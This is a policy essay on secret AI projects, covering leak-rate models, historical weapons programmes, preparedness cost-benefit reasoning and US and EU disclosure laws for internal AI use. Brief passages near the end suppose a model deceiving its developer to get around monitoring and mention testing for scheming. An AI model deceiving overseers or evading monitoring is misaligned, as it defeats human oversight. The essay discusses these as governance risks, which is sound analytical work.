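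A more serious weakness of both models is that they treat leaks as independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, describes the process as memoryless, so a leak is no more likely after a bad year than after a good one. But colleagues share managers, financial interests and often a view of their work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole staff is completely loyal, and that otherwise each person leaks at a rate of 0.2% a year. The average rate is still 0.1%, but 1,000 people now have a 57% chance of keeping the secret for a year, up from 37%. Their chance of keeping it for five years rises from 0.7% to 50%. Loyalty can also collapse suddenly, for example after a frightening test result, so many years without a leak do not guarantee another.

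The models also assume that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, which Hagen disputes using one of Grimes's own cases. In 2006, a technician named Mark Klein alleged that the telephone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, revealed related information. Little happened until Snowden produced documents in 2013. If the public believes only one leak in ten, a leak rate of 0.1% is effectively 0.01%, and 1,000 people have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year.

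An AI researcher who raised the alarm could easily meet the same disbelief. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that people would dismiss a claim that AI was massively speeding up research, because they have heard so much hype. It suggests they would be a little more likely to believe that an AI had caused real harm. A commenter warned that repeated false alarms would make a true one even harder to believe, and said a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the model at work or a large amount of internal correspondence. The author became somewhat more hopeful after this exchange, and advised potential whistleblowers to work out in advance what evidence would convince whom. Legal protection for whistleblowers would also affect the leak rate.

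### Three programmes that stayed hidden

If everyone on the payroll counted as an insider, and each insider had a 0.1% chance of exposing the programme in a given year, a programme with 7,000 people would have less than a 0.1% chance of staying secret for one year. Three government weapons programmes of at least that size stayed secret for much longer, though the staff numbers are rough.

| Programme | People employed | Time hidden | Who found out |
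|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 130,000 at its peak | 3 years (1942–45) | Soviet intelligence, early on, through spies; the public, when the United States used the bomb |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | 7,000 | 10 years (1981–91) | UN inspectors, after Iraq lost a war |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | 30,000–60,000 | 17 years (1972–89) | British intelligence, from a defector |

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public mainly because most of its workers did not know what they were making. Only a handful of congressional leaders received a briefing. Harry Truman, who had investigated war spending as a senator, learned the full story only after he became president.

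The Soviet Union found out about the project. At least four people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed information to Soviet intelligence. If 2,000 people there understood the project's aim for two years, the leak rate was at least four in 4,000 person-years, or 0.1% per person per year. The figure of 2,000 is a guess, and halving it would double the rate. The secrecy was also a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

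Iraq hid most of its nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies until after the 1991 Gulf War. It secretly began trying to enrich uranium for a weapon after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Inspectors kept visiting its main nuclear site throughout the 1980s, but they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. Intelligence agencies did not expect one of its enrichment methods, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. When the war began, the coalition knew of only a few of the programme's sites. A defector and inspectors with much wider powers revealed the rest after Iraq's defeat.

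The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. If 30,000 people worked on it for 17 years before the first senior insider defected, the leak rate was about 0.0002% per person per year, half of Grimes's lowest estimate. Fear probably explains much of this, as it does in Iraq, so these rates are a poor guide to how well a company in a democracy could keep a secret. It could more easily do as the Manhattan Project did and limit how many people understood the whole project, especially if AI did most of the work.

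In 1979, ten years before a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had run one of the programme's institutes and described the programme to British intelligence in 1989. The British and American governments raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme publicly only in 1992. A government that discovered a rival's secret AI project might also keep quiet, to protect its source or to bargain, and the rival's own citizens would still not know about the project.

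## Deciding whether to prepare, and how much

If a project can pull ahead within a year and stay secret for most of that time, governments will have to respond with the laws, staff and equipment they already have. Putting these in place beforehand costs money, and some of them create new dangers. Planners therefore have to decide which preparations are worth making for an event that may never happen.

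### Why waiting is costly

New institutions take a long time to build. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that a government would need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design legal powers flexible enough for a technology nobody has seen yet.

Recent American attempts to prepare have been slow. In January 2024, the US government used the Defense Production Act to collect information privately from AI developers, and that September it proposed a permanent reporting rule. Fist and colleagues note that it never finalised the rule. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers reached Congress in May 2025 but had not become law when they published their report 15 months later.

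Suppose a system for detecting hidden projects takes three years to build, and the first clear warning comes nine months before the event. A government that waits for the warning will finish the system 27 months after the event. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the evidence dilemma in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and compare waiting to buying home insurance after seeing smoke. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of the think tank's research on AGI is that crisis tools need to be developed long before the crisis.

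People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which kept predicting for over a decade that solar power's growth would level off or fall. Instead, the industry grew roughly 25% a year, enough to make it nine times as large in ten years.

Governments that wait may also pass worse laws. Fist and colleagues expect the public to demand action if serious harms appear. They fear that politicians would respond with crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would also block useful AI.

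Lawmakers who act early can regulate the wrong thing. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build their ability to regulate while holding back on detailed rules.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that preparation costs C a year and would avert a share k of a loss L. If the loss has a probability p of happening in any year, preparation averts an expected pkL a year. It pays for itself if this is more than C, which means that

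p > C / (kL).

Suppose a programme costs $2 billion a year and would avert 5% of a $10 trillion loss, which is about a third of annual US output. The programme would save $500 billion if the disaster happened, so it breaks even if the yearly probability of the disaster is 2/500, or 0.4%. These inputs are examples, not estimates.

In the formula, p is the probability of the disaster, which is lower than the probability of a secret or sudden project. A planner who puts the chance of such a project at 10% a year would have to believe that at least one in 25 of these projects would end in a loss of this size.

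The answer depends heavily on how well the preparations work.

| Share of the loss averted (k) | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 89% |

If k is below 0.02%, the programme costs more than it saves even if the disaster is certain. Nobody has measured k for any of these preparations, and there may be no good way to do so before the event, though exercises can at least expose a plan that would avert nothing. Delay also raises the break-even probability, to nearly 0.6% in the main example if the programme takes three years to build, because ten years of spending then provide only seven years of protection.

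A planner deciding how much to spend should apply the formula to each increase in spending separately. Suppose p is 1%, the first $2 billion averts 5% of the loss, and a second $2 billion averts another 1%. The first sum saves an expected $5 billion a year and the second only $1 billion. Together they still look worthwhile, at $6 billion saved for $4 billion spent, but the government would do better to spend only the first $2 billion.

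Winter and Bullock would spend much more freely. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, the stakes are so high that the 5% chance of it working justifies the cost many times over. That depends on how much a working measure helps. If it averts 5% of the loss, k is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, and the $2 billion programme breaks even only at a yearly probability of 8%. Their conclusion holds for cheap measures, or for losses far above $10 trillion.

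### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts every dollar equally, although a dollar matters more to people a disaster has made poorer. Economists describe this effect with an index of relative risk aversion. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a value of 1.4 from US federal guidance. At that value, if a disaster halved everyone's income, an extra dollar would be worth about 2.6 times as much as before (2^1.4).

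Lives and liberty are harder to measure in money. Governments routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, but there is no comparable price for losing the ability to vote a government out. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no clear way to put a number on breaking that principle. They also point out that some people consider extinction immeasurably bad because it would prevent all future lives. If L is infinite, the formula justifies any expense for any probability above zero, so it no longer helps anyone choose between threats.

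A planner can still use the formula for budgets, but restrictions on liberty need a separate judgment about who would lose which rights and whether a court or a later legislature could restore them.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probabilities as well. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, but AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs an exact p, but a break-even test only requires knowing whether p is above a threshold. If the guesses run from 0.1% to 10% a year, a measure with a threshold of 0.01% passes on all of them, while they don't settle whether a measure with a threshold of 0.4% passes.

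### Measures that are useful in any case

The easiest preparations to justify are low-regret measures, which cost little or pay for themselves even if the feared scenario never happens. Fist and colleagues published 23 of them in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The think tank's researchers admit in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They therefore set five criteria for measures worth taking now. A measure should:

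- apply only to AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- be cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

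A programme that would be useful in any case has a lower break-even probability. If its other benefits are worth B a year, the break-even probability becomes (C − B) / (kL). In the $2 billion example, other benefits of $1.5 billion a year would reduce it from 0.4% to 0.1%. The remaining criteria mostly concern drawbacks that would not appear in a budget.

One of the 23 recommendations is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from the same think tank would give it 184 staff. The expertise of more evaluators would help other agencies deal with ordinary cyber and biological threats, and hiring them would not by itself restrict anyone or slow the spread of AI. If there were a 1% chance each year of a $10 trillion loss, CAISI would justify an $84 million budget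 if it reduced the expected loss by a thousandth.

The recommendation does less well on misuse. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and sign contracts with them, for example to subsidise computing for their safety teams. An evaluator that pays the companies it evaluates may favour them over smaller competitors. If companies can refuse to admit government staff, the cautious ones may bear most of the burden.

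Another recommendation is for intelligence agencies to collect more information on AI development in China and help American developers keep out spies. This would not slow the use of AI, and catching thieves and chip smugglers is useful whatever happens to AI research. Cautious developers would also be less likely to lose their lead to theft.

However, the programme would be easy to abuse. The White House would set it up through a classified memorandum, so the public could not check its limits. More analysts would also see raw intelligence. The agencies would help companies tighten monitoring and keep information within separate teams, so fewer employees would know enough to warn the public about a secret project. The recommendation is much safer alongside whistleblower protection, which Fist and colleagues propose separately.

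### What can wait for better AI

Some preparation may be a waste because AI will soon do it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a strong version of this argument, in which the only thing worth working on now is making superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safe. The reasoning is that if a superintelligence turns against people, their other plans won't matter, and if it does what they want, it can solve their other problems.

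They accept this for some tasks. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon speed up the search enormously, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion.

The argument fails for problems that arrive before the help does. A politician or company head could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. Citizens could not then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because whoever took control would own it.

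Other problems come late but have to be dealt with early. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may influence how many drones they build later. Negotiators need years to conclude a treaty, and officials need time to learn the subject. Politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, so voters and boards may already be choosing the people who will be in charge when transformative AI arrives.

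Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. A cautious government should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has succeeded, it has little reason to make such a deal, and it might break one it had made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making these promises credible would be very difficult.

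Governments can also change procurement rules and train staff so that they can start using AI advice sooner. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public.

Leaving problems for later AI to solve is riskier if that AI is developed in secret, because only the project's owners would have it. Legislators and courts would have to rely on weaker public models when they most needed good advice. A government therefore cannot put off passing laws, training staff and setting limits on power, but it could leave some technical work, such as writing software to analyse inspection data, until AI can do it cheaply.

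### Objections to preparing

Sceptics can point out that a disaster requires five steps: AI automates research, progress accelerates, no bottleneck stops it in time, outsiders miss it or fail to react, and somebody or something does enormous damage. If each step had a 30% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five would be 0.24%. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.024% a year, and the $2 billion programme would have to avert more than 80% of the loss to pay for itself. Governments face many other unlikely disasters and can't spend billions on each.

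This is a good argument against expensive measures that have no other use. It is weaker against cheap ones, since at the same probability CAISI's budget would break even by averting about 3.5% of the loss. The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If each step had a 70% probability, the yearly probability would be about 1.7%, roughly 70 times as high.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the danger may turn out not to exist. They compare the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI acting against human intentions to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or 100%, and more observations showed which. Astronomers could make those observations only because they already had telescopes. Independent evaluators and disclosure laws would serve the same purpose for AI, so the comparison supports paying for them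 early.

Another objection is that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary policy to keep up. Companies have to turn a new ability into products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before it changes the economy. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. In a 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he and Kapoor note that the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts their view of its economic effects so far. Thompson points to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%.

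The forum post *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A developer that uses its own AI for research doesn't have to wait for customers either, so slow growth in the wider economy is weak evidence about the pace inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, but this would stop being true if a developer stopped releasing its best models.

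They support some preparation, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies and hope people on all sides will support them. But they oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because they expect such limits to concentrate power and to fail once the technology leaks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more worrying objection is that governments will abuse the powers they acquire. They are most suspicious of measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass the legislature through emergency orders. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed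 a narrower version. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If governments gain new powers with each new technology, those powers may become permanent.

Even a small risk of abuse can outweigh the benefits. At p = 1%, the $2 billion programme averts $5 billion in expected losses a year, a net gain of $3 billion. If abuse could also do $10 trillion of damage, an extra 0.03% chance of it each year would cancel the gain.

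But an unprepared government would probably not respond with restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that policymakers who neglect resilience will be forced into more extreme measures later. A legislature that writes emergency powers in advance can give them an expiry date and let courts review them, before anyone knows who will hold them. Even so, those powers can be abused from the day they become law. It is safer to build expertise and gather information first, and to create new powers only for tasks that existing law clearly can't handle.

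Warnings about secret foreign projects may increase the suspicion that leads governments to start their own. Winter and Bullock recount that Aschenbrenner, who warned about Chinese spying on AI laboratories, also proposed that the United States bar private companies from working on transformative AI and spend trillions on a government project. Even a package of low-regret measures can send mixed signals. Fist and colleagues recommend both tighter chip controls to extend America's lead over China and joint work with China on managing risks, but Chinese officials may pay more attention to the chip controls.

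Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other by neglecting AI safety, since accidents mostly harm the country where they happen. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. But their argument doesn't cover military AI, where suspicion of a secret rival would matter most.

Governments would remain suspicious and act on rumours even if officials said nothing. Better detection can calm a rival as well as alarm it, for example by showing that a suspicious site is harmless. Officials can avoid making the problem worse by stating how uncertain their evidence is and starting with measures that would be useful whoever the rival was.

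### Openness and secrecy

Fear of a race has also led some people to argue that developers should keep their work secret. Bostrom analysed this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and pointed out that the effects of openness depend on what a developer is open about, which could be its code, scientific findings, data, safety methods, goals or the abilities of its systems.

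He worried that sharing code and science would leave many developers nearly tied at the end of the race. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a competitor go first. A safe system might also run a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, which only a clear leader could accept. More competitors also make it more likely that somebody will skip the safety work. If each has a 10% chance of doing so independently, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

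On the other hand, Bostrom thought a closer race would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. An important exception is when computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing. Openness then gives every small team all the other ideas, and any of them might find the last one. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, which would let outsiders help with safety and supervise a project's plans. He was more doubtful about revealing what systems could do.

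Kokotajlo once opposed openness for a similar reason. He expected it to cause an intense race that somebody careless or power-hungry would win, and thought the best protection was for responsible people to reach AGI first. In his post for AI Futures Project, he says he now thinks rivals will race about as hard with or without openness, so a serious slowdown would take an international agreement. He also decided he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, which even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse.

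Kokotajlo had also treated openness too simply, as a range from publishing everything to near-total secrecy. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people in charge. Scientists would study the models and check the developer's argument that the models are safe, but the developer would protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from terrorists. He says he is not confident in these views, and is even less confident in any particular set of policies.

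The main remaining disagreement is over whether to reveal a system's abilities. Kokotajlo thinks China's government would learn little from disclosure because its spies will find out anyway. This argument weakens as developers improve their security, which he expects them to do. If the spies fail, a rival could learn from an announcement that a particular approach works and is worth billions of dollars. Disclosure might still be the right choice, since legislators cannot oversee a system they have never heard of, but it would help rivals more than Kokotajlo suggests.

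The case for secrecy is strongest for a system's weights, because anyone who stole them would have the system without paying to train it. Fist and colleagues would also keep secret the details of some breakthroughs that foreign companies have not made. But they want general technical measures published, and they think leading American and Chinese developers already know most of these.

Sometimes a short delay in releasing a model is enough. If a new model can find flaws in software, its developer can let defenders use it first, so they can repair the flaws before attackers find them. Fist and colleagues mention an American government programme that provides 30 days of early access. They think a delay would help much less with biological weapons, because defenders have no equivalent of a quick software repair.

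A developer could also give sensitive information only to the government, which Fist and colleagues accept for some particularly sensitive material. This is a reasonable way to keep the information from foreign rivals, but it offers no protection if the government is running the secret project or has agreed to help conceal it. In those cases, someone outside the executive, such as a legislative committee, would also need to know that the system exists and roughly what it can do.

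## Requiring developers to disclose what they have built

A legislative committee can question a developer about a secret system only if it knows the system exists. Most AI laws leave disclosure to the developer and require it only on the day of release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this approach to product regulation, where regulators assume that companies finish products before selling them and that the danger begins with the sale. But an AI model that helps design its successor does important work before anyone can buy it. Regulators start earlier in some other industries. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they begin testing.

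Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the American and European rules. The rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal use. They require checks at fixed moments, although the systems change continuously. They also give regulators no independent way to learn what a company has built.

Three American states have passed laws that partly close these gaps. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day, although some of its duties start a year later. The three laws share much of their wording.

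### What should trigger a report

All three laws cover developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, which is about a month's work for 100,000 H100s if each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. In California and New York, the law applies to a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to be this large. A developer therefore knows in advance whether the rule will apply, and an inspector could check the developer's compute figure against its chips and electricity bills.

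Compute becomes a worse guide to ability as software improves. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example from Stix and colleagues, a system that takes slightly more than 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years, and the rule will no longer cover it. Ten doublings of efficiency would reduce the requirement to about 10^23. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

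Only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have to report on internal use. This spares small firms the paperwork, but it would also exempt a start-up that had raised $10 billion and sold nothing, which is the kind of company that might keep a transformative system to itself. A threshold based on compute spending would cover that start-up and still exempt small firms.

A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability in tests. Kwon and Casper's examples include sophisticated deception and advanced skill in biology or chemistry. Test results track danger more closely than compute does. However, companies could delay the tests or train their models to get scores that avoid triggering the law. The law would have to set a testing schedule, and someone would have to keep replacing tests that had become too easy.

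The share of research done by AI would be the most direct sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, but people disagree about how to measure it. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code. About a year later, METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. A threshold of AI writing half the code would have been crossed far too early to signal acceleration, while a threshold based on pace would depend on an index whose results change with the choice of models.

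Regulators could also ask what a system does, whatever the company calls it. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether staff rely on it for consequential work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These are good questions, but regulators would struggle to verify the answers. It would be easier to check compliance with a rule that companies must report a model once the total compute used to run it reaches a set limit, though this rule might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

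A planner can combine several triggers. Training compute could trigger a light early duty to register the model, and any one of the other signs could then trigger a full report. A false alarm would mean some paperwork for the company, which is much less harmful than missing a system could be.

The state laws are weakest in defining when they cover internal use. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than releasing a model to the public. The three states have since defined it narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and they cover internal use in separate clauses. Under one clause, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". None of the laws defines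 "extensively", so a company could treat months of use by its researchers as a trial.

### What to report, and to whom

All three laws require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

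This definition covers loss of control but leaves out many other dangers of a secret project. If a model tripled the speed of research and obeyed every order, its developer could decide that there was no catastrophic risk to assess. The summary would then not have to mention that the company's leaders might be gaining enormous power.

Stix and colleagues propose that developers write a system card, a document setting out a model's abilities, test results and safety measures, before they first use the model internally. Cleared staff and the relevant government agencies would receive it. To judge how far ahead a project was, an agency would also need the date of first use, a comparison with the company's best public model and a list of what the new model may do without permission. The list matters because a model that can start its own training runs needs closer attention than one that only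 answers questions.

California sends the summaries to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the office's online portal, which also takes incident reports from the public. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois uses its emergency management agency. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. This protects trade secrets and makes candour less risky for companies, but the public has to rely on a few officials to recognise an important report.

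The officials who receive internal-use summaries also need permission to share them. New York's law expressly lets them send the summaries to other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. California's emergency office could therefore learn that a company's research was accelerating sharply but have no express authority to tell the legislature. A short amendment naming a legislative committee as a recipient would fix this.

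The summaries are due every three months, which is frequent for AI law but slow compared with an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example with r = 2, the last five of the ten doublings take three months, so a company's software could become 32 times as efficient between two reports. California also lets the developer set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state, while New York has to agree to any change.

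Between reports, the company largely decides which changes are important enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. Each change is minor, so none triggers a disclosure, yet by March the model may be much more capable. Suppose each day's work raises some measure of ability by 1% and the company discloses only changes above 5%. After 90 days the measure would be about 2.4 times as high, and the company would have disclosed none of the changes. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each version with the last one they reported instead of the previous day's.

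### Who checks the reports

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. California has no such requirement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models, so officials can contact the company but may not know which models to ask about. New York's new office can write additional reporting rules, so it might be able to require a list of models without a new law.

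The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. These powers are far stronger than any state's. But Kwon and Casper point out that the department would have to know which company to ask, and that the bill's main penalty is a ban on releasing a model. A company that never intended to release its model could therefore break the law for years.

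The states mostly rely on developers to report truthfully. Companies may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an honest mistake made on reasonable grounds is not an offence. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be liable. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Kwon and Casper mention fines that grow with revenue, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system. Either would be a stronger deterrent, but only if false statements were detected.

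From 2028, Illinois will require an independent audit every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The audit requirement improves on the laws in California and New York. But the auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and so could approve every procedure without judging how powerful the newest model is. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

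### Four months of internal use

Suppose a large developer starts using a much stronger model on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 June, 120 days later. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The company operates in all three states and in Europe, and submitted its most recent quarterly summaries the day before it began using the model.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside a company depends on how one reads it. Its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, and it is not obvious that internal use counts. But the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model as being on the market once the developer has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act reaches most internal models in operational use, because staff need to connect a model to tools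 before it is much use to them. They also think that the exemption for scientific research would not cover work on commercial models, though neither interpretation has been tested.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires them to manage risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But developers must submit a detailed model report only when the model goes on the market, so Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive little more than a general safety framework for an internal model. This seems hard to reconcile with their own reading of the Act, because if building the model into an internal system counts as putting it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

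| Regime | What the developer would owe | By what day | What could stay hidden until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | About day 90, or later on a reasonable schedule it sets itself | Test data, and any ability it does not consider a catastrophic risk |
| New York | The same summary, plus a company registration | Registration before day 0; summary about day 90 unless the state agrees to another date | The same; the register does not list models |
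| Illinois | The same summary and registration | As in New York | The same; audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice to the European Commission that the model has passed 10^25 operations; safety framework; detailed model report | Notice within two weeks of passing the threshold; detailed report on day 0 or day 120, depending on the reading | On the narrow reading, the model's abilities and test results |
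| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not law) | Code, data and weights, if the government asks | No fixed day | Everything, if the government does not know to ask |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the public anything before day 120. The three states should have received something by day 90, but a company could describe the risks of its "internal models" in general terms without revealing that one was far ahead of the rest. If progress continued at the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the company would meanwhile have made nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

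A safety incident could require the company to disclose sooner. If the model deceived its developer on day 60 to get around monitoring, and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, the company would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. California allows 15 days. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the company 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. However, the laws treat stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the company's best model on day 60, and the theft alone would not require an incident report.

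### Federal bills and the future of state laws

A federal law could improve on this patchwork or weaken it. The leading House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), covers developers that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. Government-licensed reviewers would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. This goes further than the Illinois audit because the reviewers would judge the quality of a company's precautions as well as its compliance.

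The July version of the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Somebody would still have to decide which laws are more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A federal law might have better audits than California's but weaker reporting on internal use. If courts compared the two laws as wholes, California's internal-use reports could disappear.

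The November elections have improved the prospects for disclosure laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They also expect that states may still move faster than Congress. In February this year, the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later withdrew the bill. He plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

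The federal government has also tried to weaken state laws without legislation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Companies want one national standard because definitions and deadlines differ between states, which costs small firms most. This argument is weaker for frontier disclosure than for consumer law, since the three state disclosure laws are nearly identical and apply mainly to a handful of large companies.

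### Voluntary promises and embedded evaluators

Companies can disclose more than the law demands. Stix and colleagues addressed their five-part framework to the companies themselves:

- Developers would test for scheming before internal use, and add controls if they found it.
- They would set rules on who may use the most advanced systems and for what.
- A dedicated team would monitor internal use, and an oversight board would supervise decisions about it.
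- Selected staff and government agencies would receive information about internal systems.
- Companies and governments would draw up joint emergency plans.

No single measure would be reliable, so each is meant to catch some of what the others miss. Stix and colleagues suggest governments could offer energy or better security in return for information. This might persuade a reluctant company, but it would also give officials a reason to keep on good terms with the developers they oversee.

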